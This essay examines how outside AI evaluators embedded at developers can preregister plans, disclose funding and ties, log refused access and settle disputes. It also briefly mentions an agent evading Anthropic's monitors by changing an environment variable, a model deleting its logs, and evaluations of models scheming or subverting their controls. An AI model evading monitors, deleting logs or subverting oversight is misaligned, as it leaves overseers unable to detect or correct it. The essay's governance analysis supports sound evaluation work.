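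The amendment also discloses what the evaluator had seen when it changed the plan. A change made before any scoring is less worrying than one made just after a bad result. The physics study follows a similar rule, under which researchers who find a flaw in a registered prediction or criterion after running experiments don't edit the original file.

### Public plans and sealed plans

If this plan were public, rivals would learn that checkpoint B exists. Everyone could also see the tasks, and text posted online often ends up in the training data of later models. A model trained on the 30 tasks might behave well on those tasks but not on others.

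Instead of publishing the plan at the start, evaluators can publish a dated cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one character. They keep the file private until the study ends, then release it so that anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the plan is the original. Adding random text to the file before hashing it stops outsiders from guessing its contents and testing their guesses against the string.

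Sealing a study plan is good at stopping the evaluator from rewriting it, but much worse at restraining the developer. Outsiders can't tell that a study has shrunk until the sealed plan is released, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent its release forever. An evaluator could also seal five plans and open only the one that matches its results.

Splitting the plan into a public page and a sealed file avoids most of these problems. The public page would give the question, the dates, the kinds of access, the number of runs and the reports to expect. The sealed file would hold the checkpoint's identifier, the tasks and the exact scoring rules. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government bodies that study AI measurement, recommends a similar split for results. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, jailbreak methods and a large share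 of test questions. Evaluators would instead describe how they built a dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and share sensitive details only with trusted bodies such as governments. A government institute could hold the sealed file on the same terms. Sealing the file would do little to hide the tasks from the developer, which can often read the prompts in its own logs.

Someone other than the evaluator should confirm the date of the plan. The physics study kept its plan in git, which records successive versions of files, so that tampering would be visible. But the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history, so tampering is sure to be visible only if someone else holds a copy. The guidelines for randomized trials recommend that an independent party, such as a journal or auditor, confirm that the plan was complete and dated before data collection began.

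### Exploratory work and changing models

The main objection to preregistration is that much of the best evaluation work doesn't start from a hypothesis. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, follow whatever looks promising. Nobody could have registered in advance that changing one environment variable would hide an agent from Anthropic's monitors. METR will revise its searches and experiments during its alignment assessment at OpenAI, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. The assessment would be worse if METR had to settle those searches on the first day.

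How much registration matters depends on what the evaluator claims. If a red-teamer finds a command that switches off a monitor, the finding is just as real after 500 failed attempts. But a claim about how often a model misbehaves, or that it never does, depends on everything the evaluator tried. "We found no way past the monitor" means little unless readers know whether the team spent an afternoon or a month. A red team can register its planned effort without naming any attacks. For example, it could plan for three people to work for 15 days on two listed systems and log every attempt.

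Evaluators can also explore first and confirm afterward. Suppose an evaluator reading transcripts notices that a model lies more often when the user mentions a deadline. The evaluator can report this as exploratory, meaning that the idea came from the data, and then register a confirmatory test, which checks the idea on new runs with the scoring fixed beforehand. The original transcripts can't serve as the test, because the evaluator chose the idea to fit them. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalized content, followed the same rule. Once the researchers had revealed the formal dataset, they could no longer use it to tune a later version and then present it again as independent evidence.

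The transcripts that Transluce will read at OpenAI already exist, so a dated plan wouldn't prove that it chose its questions before the data existed. Transluce could ask OpenAI to hold back a random half of the transcripts until it had read the first half and registered what it would look for in the second. If six weeks is too short for both steps, an exploratory finding is still worth publishing, as long as the report labels it as exploratory.

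An evaluator can set rules in advance for handling some changes. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher gives a model more context if it answers fewer than 20% of the questions correctly in a pilot, and switches to harder questions from a backup set if it answers more than 90% correctly. A plan could also include a rule for what happens if the developer replaces the model.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using the rapid release of new models to limit p-hacking. Researchers finalize a test on current models, register it along with criteria for eligible future models, and run it on the first eligible model released afterward, which they can't have tuned the test to. The team tried this on two tasks with known answers. One had models judge whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably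 none were. The team looked for prompts and settings that produced a false result on one model. In 73.9% of cases on the peer-review task and 72.7% on the other, the false result didn't appear on the next model. In their own preregistered test, six of seven false results disappeared.

The method is less conclusive for safety problems, because a real flaw can also disappear when the developer fixes it. If the log deletions don't recur on the next model, the first test may have been misleading or the new model may be better. The method also can't help anyone decide whether to release the current model.

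### Who registers plans now

Proposals to preregister studies of language software date back at least to *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021). The paper favored registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. That would catch a badly designed test early, but an ordinary journal review would probably be too slow for a six-week assessment. The recent preregistered studies described above show that the method is practical, though none of them depended on a developer agreeing to give inside access.

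Official guidance doesn't call for registering study plans. *Best Practice* for automated tests, from the same government network (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), says evaluators should define what they are measuring in advance. If they refine the protocol as they go, they should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The instructions for designing a protocol don't mention depositing it with anyone. *Best Practice* also excludes red-teaming and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which are central to the embedded assessments at OpenAI. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their framework for good evaluations but leave it to separate registries, because their reporting tool covers only what evaluators normally publish.

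No access agreement with public terms requires preregistration, although EU platform law already requires researchers who want platforms' data to submit research plans. The closest substitutes are the announcements Apollo Research and Transluce made before their work at OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A day later, on October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its models subvert their alignment and controls:

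1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Somebody would detect subversive reasoning.

The November pilot adopted close versions of all four claims, and Apollo Research said it would publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three subjects. Because both texts are public, readers can see that the wording of the fourth claim changed. In October the claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In November Apollo planned to examine whether it "would be detectable", a lower standard that a developer could meet even if nobody was checking for such reasoning. The change may be accidental, but registering the plan would have created a record of the change and the reason for it.

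The announcement has already proved useful. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Readers can compare that with the four claims to see how much it leaves out. The article doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to the whole pilot or only to its first stage, which concerns training. A plan that named the models, checkpoints and records OpenAI had promised would have made the dispute much easier to judge.

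Transluce announced its subject, the kinds of access it would get and the limits on publication a few weeks before starting. But it referred only to a "handful" of models and "select" evaluations, and said it couldn't predict exactly what its report would include. It also didn't specify how poorly an evaluation must detect deception to count as inadequate. If Transluce examined ten evaluations and wrote about six, readers couldn't tell from the announcement that four were missing.

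Transluce hadn't yet seen the evaluations, so it could hardly have been more specific about them. It could still register a plan during the first week, after OpenAI shows it the list of evaluations and before it examines any results.

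## Disclosing funding, other ties and limits on access

A registered plan lets readers compare what an evaluator meant to do with what it did, but the plan doesn't cover who paid for the work, whether anyone on the team was hoping for a job at the developer, or how much access the developer refused. Readers who can't repeat the study need those facts to judge how far to trust it.

### What a useful disclosure covers

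"The developer supported this work" is true of almost any embedded assessment, so it helps nobody. An invented evaluator with an annual budget of $2 million might write this instead:

> The developer paid us no fee. It supplied computing worth about $400,000 and lent us laptops and desks. We have no other contracts with it. Nobody on the team owns shares in the developer, but one member's spouse owns shares in a competitor. Another member began discussing a job with the developer in the third week and left the study the same day. The developer rejected one of the nine people we proposed, on security grounds. We asked for 14 kinds of access and received 11. An appendix lists the other three.

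Free computing is easy to leave out of a disclosure because no money changes hands. The developer's gift here equals a fifth of the evaluator's budget but would be less than 1% of a $50 million budget, so readers need to know the evaluator's other income to judge how much the gift matters. The laptops cost little, but the developer may be able to see what the evaluators do on them.

Shares in the developer give the holder a reason to be lenient, while shares in a competitor give a reason to be harsh. Other contracts matter because an evaluator that does an assessment for free may still be selling the same company something else. Hiring talks can be the strongest tie for the person involved, whose salary might double, even if the evaluating organization gains nothing.

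The disclosure should cover the developer's approval of staff because it affects who gets access. OpenAI's grounds for screening Transluce's staff are reasonable, but one of them, conflicts of interest, can be interpreted broadly. A developer could reject a former employee who resigned over safety by claiming that they have a grudge, and so exclude someone who knows where to look for problems. Stating how many people the developer rejected, and on what grounds, would reveal any pattern without naming anyone.

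Disclosing a tie also doesn't remove it. The hypothetical evaluator removed one tie when the job-seeker left the study. It disclosed the free computing but kept it, and will presumably want more next year.

### FrontierMath

Evaluators can disclose only what their contracts allow. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, faced this limit with FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original, very difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for it.

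On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support. OpenAI's involvement drew wide attention only in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known of it. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had made significant contributions were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

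Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that until around the launch of o3, the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the data. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

The access mattered more than the money because a company that holds a test and its answers can use them to choose among versions of a model, even without training on the problems, and this tends to inflate the score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, but that doesn't settle the question because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

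Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and data access from the start. It also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and it arranged to hold back the solutions to about 50. The disclosure left OpenAI's ownership in place, but the held-back solutions let Epoch check a score against answers OpenAI didn't have.

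One sentence in the contract would have prevented most of the trouble:

> The Evaluator may disclose at any time who funds the work, what the Developer supplies and which of the Evaluator's materials the Developer can see.

The words "at any time" matter most because they would have let Epoch tell the mathematicians before they wrote any problems, when they could still have declined to contribute.

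### AEF-1

Since December 4, 2025, evaluators have had a common form for such disclosures, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). This standard and checklist comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the Forum has twelve member organizations.

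*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as the standard's first author. The other authors include Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard they use to report on themselves. They know well which terms developers resist, but they also had an interest in a standard they could meet.

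METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) gives the standard's three subjects as independence, access and transparency.

Under AEF-1, the developer (which it calls the "system provider") must not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes held by the developer's competitors and evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

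**Access.** As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues summarize below, an evaluator needs more than an account on the developer's system. It needs to be able to make open-ended queries at least, and ideally to have access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, and enough time to work thoroughly.

**Transparency and autonomy.** The evaluator decides on the scope, the methods and how to present the results, and explains its methods to readers.

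*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation by somebody who already has access. It doesn't address who gets access or whether they can keep it.

An evaluator reports against the standard by publishing its checklist answers with its findings. One question asks whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR answered "No" in its November assessment of Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* also included the checklist, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. Because every evaluator answers the same questions, readers can compare reports more easily. A published minimum may also help evaluators negotiate. Under the contract it had in 2024, Epoch could not have made the disclosures that AEF-1 requires. With a standard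 in place, Epoch could have cited it when OpenAI asked for silence.

Support for AEF-1 is narrower than it may appear. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, had more than 100 signatories at release, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. All signed in a personal capacity. The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms, so signing it didn't mean endorsing every clause of the standard. It names three early adopters, Transluce, METR and SecureBio. None is an AI developer, and all three employ people who wrote AEF-1.

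### What the checklist misses

In the most detailed criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals and finds AEF-1 looser in several places.

The employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator who left the developer last week could truthfully answer "No". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives examples from two of the early adopters. A METR employee who had left OpenAI worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't show the earlier job. A co-author of Transluce's report on how models behave in conversations about mental health had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the documentation of GPT-4o, one of the models in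 the study. A journal would normally expect a paper to disclose both ties, although neither shows that the person's judgment was biased.

The checklist question also leaves out future employment. During METR's November assessment, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but an evaluator could answer the question in full without mentioning them.

Another gap concerns competitors. AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by its rivals, though it requires disclosure of their equity stakes. Guidelines from two American heart associations treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. Panel members with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

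Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 treats family and donors. AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse or equivalent partner. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister and sets up an organization to evaluate his old company. No specific question on the checklist covers this arrangement. Donors also don't have to disclose their own stakes in AI companies.

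These objections to the checklist are fair, but they are somewhat harsh as criticism of the whole standard, because its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would cover most of them. Anyone who reads that duty honestly would mention a pending job offer. But people under pressure tend to answer only what they are asked, and a general duty leaves each evaluator to decide what is relevant. Adding a few questions to the checklist would fix much of this with very little extra work: who on the team has worked or consulted for the developer in the past four years, who has discussed a job there since the study was first proposed, and whether close relatives or major donors hold stakes in the developer.

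### The evaluators compared

The four evaluators at OpenAI have quite different ties to developers. METR's entry below describes its latest completed study, which was at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What the developer provides | Other ties | What readers will learn about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Computing, devices and workspace, but no payment | OpenAI approves its embedded staff | Access requested, approved and declined |
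| METR | Free use of models, but no payment | One evaluator in job talks with Anthropic | Which important evidence METR could and could not discuss |
| Apollo Research | Tools and computing for tests | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | Conditions of the work, and questions it could not assess |
| Goodfire | Access for researchers who use Goodfire's own platform | Investment by Anthropic in 2025; reported takeover interest from OpenAI | Findings as the collaboration progresses |

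METR has gone furthest in avoiding developers' money. It says that it is funded by donations and that its policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free tokens (the units developers use to meter the use of their models). METR used the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent most of the free tokens from Anthropic on data analysis in the November study. The gift therefore saved METR the cost of an analysis tool, in addition to letting it query the model under study.

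Transluce declined payment for its pilot, which removes one reason to please OpenAI. OpenAI's computing resources are harder to decline, because evaluators can hardly test an internal model on their own machines. The devices and workspace OpenAI provides are also partly security measures. Disclosure is therefore probably the most anyone can ask for when it comes to computing, devices and workspace.

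Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI to test training meant to prevent scheming, study how awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, and examine whether models come to favor whatever earns a high grade over what users want. That experience helps Apollo know what to look for, but it also means that Apollo will assess some methods it helped OpenAI study, and it may be less critical of them than an outsider would be. Its announcement names these projects, so readers can take them into account. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and its reports should state whether OpenAI is a customer.

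Goodfire has the most complicated ties. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, though an investment alone doesn't show that Anthropic has any control. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a larger financial reason to stay on good terms with it than any evaluation fee could create. This would matter less if everyone treated Goodfire's work as technical help and not as an outside check on OpenAI.

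### A log of requests and refusals

Ties to the developer give an evaluator reasons to withhold findings, and limits on access can prevent it from finding anything in the first place. Readers can't see those limits unless someone discloses them. Transluce has promised to publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's answers. It has also told readers in advance that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which makes it harder to claim that the pilot fulfills Altman's pledge.

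A good log might look like this invented one:

| Request | Answer | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| December 8: transcripts from an earlier training run | Approved on December 10 | None |
| December 12: 5,000 queries to a second model | Approved for 500 on December 19 | Could detect common failures but not rare ones |
| December 15: the scoring rules for a deception test | Declined on December 18 as commercially sensitive | Could not tell why the test passed 40 doubtful answers |
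| December 17: an interview with the engineer who wrote the test | No answer by January 12 | As above |

The dates matter because an approval that arrives two days before the end of a study is close to a refusal. Partial approvals also need to be recorded in detail. If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 queries, an evaluator with 5,000 queries will almost certainly see it, but one with 500 has about a 61% chance of missing it. An entry that reads only "queries: approved" would hide this difference. Unanswered requests need their own category, because a developer can avoid refusing a request by not replying to it.

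Even a complete log can leave out access that evaluators wanted, because they may not ask for what they expect the developer to refuse. A log with no refusals could mean that the developer granted generous access or that the evaluator avoided asking for more. Including requests made during negotiations would help, as it does in a registered plan.

Disclosing limits on access can achieve more before the work ends. A log published with the final report can explain the gaps to readers, but by then it is too late to fill them. Apollo Research secured OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" rights. Less than three weeks after announcing its four-month pilot, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the assignment. According to EconoTimes, the limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against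 users or whether safeguards would detect it. Most of the pilot still remained, so OpenAI had time to reconsider.

### Why disclosure leaves dependence in place

An evaluator that discloses $400,000 of free computing from a developer will still need that much computing next year. It still depends on the developer to renew its access, so it has as much reason as before to keep the developer happy. Readers who learn of the gift may suspect that the report is too gentle, but they can't tell by how much, so they don't know whether to treat "low risk" as "moderate risk" or accept it as written.

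A doctor who distrusts a company-funded clinical trial can often look for another one. But the only outsiders who have studied an unreleased AI model may be the evaluators its developer admitted, and all of them may have similar ties.

Adan and colleagues examined this kind of dependence in twelve African projects to evaluate AI and in three joint testing exercises by government AI institutes. They distinguished authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, money and access to models. Evaluators who had authority only over the design were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted the ability to continue an evaluation over time as part of independence. The distinction is still useful in Transluce's case, because Transluce has editorial control over its report but OpenAI controls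 nearly everything needed to produce it.

The researchers treated philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. A developer could narrow this difference by making the credits irrevocable from the start. Grants also bring ties. Bak-Coleman argues that many Forum members depend on donors and foundations with links to the AI industry. If so, replacing a developer's money with a donor's may shift the conflict to the donor, where it is harder to see.

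### Removing ties, and what it costs

The easiest measure is to ban pay that depends on the outcome. The Forum's open letter rules out "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings." Few contracts would openly offer a bonus for a good report, but making the last installment due when the developer "accepts" the report has much the same effect. Paying the whole fee in advance, or on fixed dates, avoids this problem. The letter would also exclude evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. This is harder, because firms that sell technical services to developers often have the skills an assessment needs.

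Contracts can't easily ban rewards that nobody has promised, such as a job, but they can require cooling-off periods. Some keep former employees from evaluating their old company for a while, and others keep evaluators from joining a company soon after assessing it. OpenAI says its protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Charnock and colleagues also list cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's secrets, which an evaluator might otherwise take to a rival. A rule written only for that purpose could bar an evaluator from joining a competitor but let the evaluated developer hire them immediately.

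The burden falls mostly on individuals. Few people understand how the leading developers train and monitor their models, and many of them learned it by working there. A four-year ban on former employees would exclude much of the field, and a one-year ban on taking jobs afterward would make evaluators harder to recruit unless somebody paid them to wait. It therefore makes sense to require disclosure over a long period but exclude people for a much shorter one. As a middle course, a contract could follow the heart associations' rule and let a recent employee of the developer explain its systems to the team but not help decide the report's conclusions.

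Staff rotation limits the familiarity that grows over long assignments. Suppose a team of six works at a developer all year, and the evaluator replaces two of them every four months. Nobody stays longer than a year, and four people who know the systems always remain. If each newcomer needs a month to learn the systems, the evaluator loses six of its 72 person-months, or about 8%. A small evaluator might not have enough qualified people to rotate. If the developer has to approve each replacement, rotation also gives it more chances to reject someone.

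A pooled fund goes further because it separates the payer from the evaluator. Developers, and perhaps governments and foundations, would pay into the fund under a fixed formula, and an independent board would choose and pay the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The proposal responds to safety claims that rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they pick.

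Suppose four developers each pay $5 million a year into a fund that gives ten evaluators $2 million each. If one developer dislikes a report and stops paying, every evaluator loses $500,000, including those that praised the developer. Under direct payment, the same developer could withdraw all $2 million from its critic without affecting the others. The fund prevents a developer from punishing only its critic, but a developer could still hurt the entire field by leaving, so contributions would need to be compulsory or fixed for several years. The Forum's letter also calls for funding that continues after unflattering findings.

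Pressure would shift to the board, where developers might lobby for friendly members. A cautious board might also keep choosing the same few established evaluators. Running the fund would take money and time that could have gone into evaluations. Unless the board also controlled access, a developer could still refuse to admit the evaluator the board chose.

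## Staff conversations, disputes and enforcement

Even a well-funded evaluator depends on the developer's engineers to explain what it finds. The engineers know which test results they distrust and which alarms nobody investigated. Employees "help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR. Access agreements therefore need rules for these conversations and a way to settle disputes over what the rules mean.

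### Whom Apollo Research may talk to

OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and Apollo Research's evaluators may talk freely with anyone on it. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that the evaluators can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list.

Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list believes that a monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage. She can write to an evaluator, but the evaluator must involve OpenAI before asking her what she means. This causes a short delay if she is happy for her managers to know. But if she has already raised the problem with them without result, she will probably not write at all, even though she may be the person the evaluator most needs to hear from.

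Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

An engineer might mention over lunch, for example, that a model began deleting its logs after a particular change to training. Apollo can then check the training records. If they confirm what the engineer said, Apollo needs no attestation, though OpenAI may still ask for redactions to protect confidential information. If there are no records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to a sentence such as "The deletions began after the change of March 3."

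This rule is sensible. An engineer at lunch may be guessing, or remembering a different model, and a company can reasonably object to seeing a guess in a public report. An attested statement is also more useful to readers than the original remark, because the company has had a chance to check it and will be accountable if it is false.

The clause is weakest when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, because readers can't tell whether the statement is wrong, unverifiable, or true and damaging. Apollo can't explain much either, since repeating the statement in a notice would publish the information OpenAI had declined to confirm. Readers might learn only that OpenAI would not attest to a statement about when the behavior began. A better clause would require the developer to answer in writing that the statement is false, unverifiable or confidential, and would let the evaluator report a week's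 silence as a refusal.

Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If OpenAI has approved eight people and only one of them worked on that change to training, the request effectively identifies the engineer. Evaluators can reduce this risk by looking for documents first, or by sending many requests together at the end of a stage.

Besides the list, Von Arx objects that only two of the four evaluators at OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff message one another about their work. Slack matters because it contains what engineers wrote before they knew an outsider would read it. It also contains much that doesn't concern evaluators, but OpenAI could deal with that by opening only the channels of the teams under study.

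OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models." OpenAI is only partly right about standards, because the AI Evaluator Forum had proposed minimum conditions for embedding evaluators two months earlier, though these were not an accepted norm. Still, a developer that has never hosted such a team has some reason to start with a short list of contacts and add to it later.

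### The October firings

Employees also take a risk when they talk to evaluators. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang co-led the program that writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

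OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called their conduct a breach of trust but didn't describe it.

The three researchers give different accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." Wang said her case concerned her access to an executive's email account, not evaluators. By her account, she had used it for recruiting, with permission, and the IT department failed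 to remove her access when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

The last of these details comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. They add that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

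The two sides therefore disagree about whether the policies were clear and about what the three people did. OpenAI could help settle the first question by publishing the rules on contact with evaluators that applied in August, without revealing anything about the three.

The firings don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for telling an evaluator about a danger. The public hasn't seen the messages, and an employee can share too much with an evaluator, as with anyone else. OpenAI also kept working with METR, though the three had feared it might stop, and named it as an embedded evaluator the following month. But two of the three say OpenAI gave their contact with outside safety groups as the reason, and one of those two was the official contact. Other employees who hear this may answer an evaluator's questions less fully, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings.

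An approved list could protect employees if it came with written rules on what the people on it may share. Existing policies leave room for doubt. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to speak up when they are unsure, but its examples of misconduct include violating security policies and "using non-approved communication channels." The second example is listed under business records, so it probably isn't aimed at contact with evaluators, but an engineer who texts an evaluator from a private phone could still wonder whether it applies.

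### Where a dispute at OpenAI goes

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly, so executives can't withhold a complaint from the committee.

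Transluce mentions no deadline for any of these steps, so a dispute could outlast the 42-day pilot. Suppose OpenAI refuses a request for test records on day 12. If the contact person takes a week to reconsider, the executives ten days and the committee two weeks, the answer comes on day 43.

Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's committee can halt the release of a model. The Foundation is the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back.

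The committee's independence is more doubtful. In September, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board, so any other committee member was overseeing a company they helped direct. The restructuring agreements required a second such director by late October. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A part-time member without staff would find it hard to judge whether a disputed passage about reinforcement learning would help a competitor, and might have to rely on the company's engineers.

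The overlap between the boards is less harmful than it would be at an ordinary company, because OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not investors' profits, when deciding on safety and security. But OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security," so a dispute over whether Transluce may publish a training record could count as either a safety matter or an ordinary commercial one.

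Even with new directors, the committee would have another conflict of interest, because it oversees OpenAI's safety practices. If Transluce finds that the company's tests for deception are poor, that reflects badly on the committee too. The committee could still act on the unredacted findings it will receive, and it would have good reason to want the tests fixed, but it is a worse judge of how much of the criticism the public should read.

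The protections METR has described at Anthropic are mostly rights to speak, such as the right to say whether redactions mattered. METR can use them to warn the public, but they don't put the disagreement before anyone who could overrule Anthropic's managers. Transluce has a better route of appeal, while METR's team at Anthropic has broader access.

The escalation process that Charnock and colleagues recommend could lead to a developer's board or to a government body. A board can stop a release quickly and is already entitled to the company's secrets, but its members answer for the company's commercial success. Officials have no stake in the product, and if they hear from evaluators at several developers, they may notice recurring flaws. But they may lack the expertise to read a training log or the legal power to act on it, and a developer might show evaluators less if anything they saw could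 reach the government. A contract could send disputes about access to the board, and evidence of imminent danger to both the board and the government body.

### What makes a promise enforceable

If a company drops a public pledge that was never part of an agreement, an evaluator generally can't sue over it. A signed contract gives the evaluator legal rights. The following example covers disputes, and its time limits are guesses at what would suit a six-week study.

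> If the parties disagree about access, staff contact, redaction or publication, either may notify the other in writing. If they have not settled the matter within 7 days, either may take it to the arbitrator both named before the work began. The arbitrator will read the disputed material in confidence and decide within 10 days. Meanwhile, the Evaluator will withhold only the disputed passage. If the Developer fails to take part or to follow the decision, the Evaluator may publish that passage unless it would help someone exploit an unrepaired security flaw. The Developer will extend the Evaluator's access by the length of any dispute over access. The Developer will not penalize an employee for answering the Evaluator's questions in good faith within the agreed scope. Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from reporting a suspected crime or serious danger to a public authority. Either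 party may publish this clause.

A dispute under this clause takes at most 17 days, and because of the extension, the developer gains nothing by dragging out an argument over access. Both sides name the arbitrator at the start because later each would know which candidate favored its case. The arbitrator must understand AI research, keep secrets and have no ties to either side, and few people meet all three requirements. The fees would also be expensive for a small nonprofit, so the developer could pay them in advance into an account that neither party controls.

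Publishing the terms lets outsiders notice when a company breaks them. The full wording is more useful than a summary. For example, outsiders would need the contract itself to know whether Transluce may refuse a redaction.

#### Why damages help little

The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to cover the injured party's loss. Suppose a developer wrongly blocks a report on a model that deceives its users. The evaluator took no fee, so it has no lost fee to claim. At most it might claim the cost of the wasted work, perhaps $216,000 for six people paid $6,000 a week for six weeks. If the model earns $10 million a day, the developer earns that much in about half an hour. The silence harmed the model's users, who didn't sign the contract.

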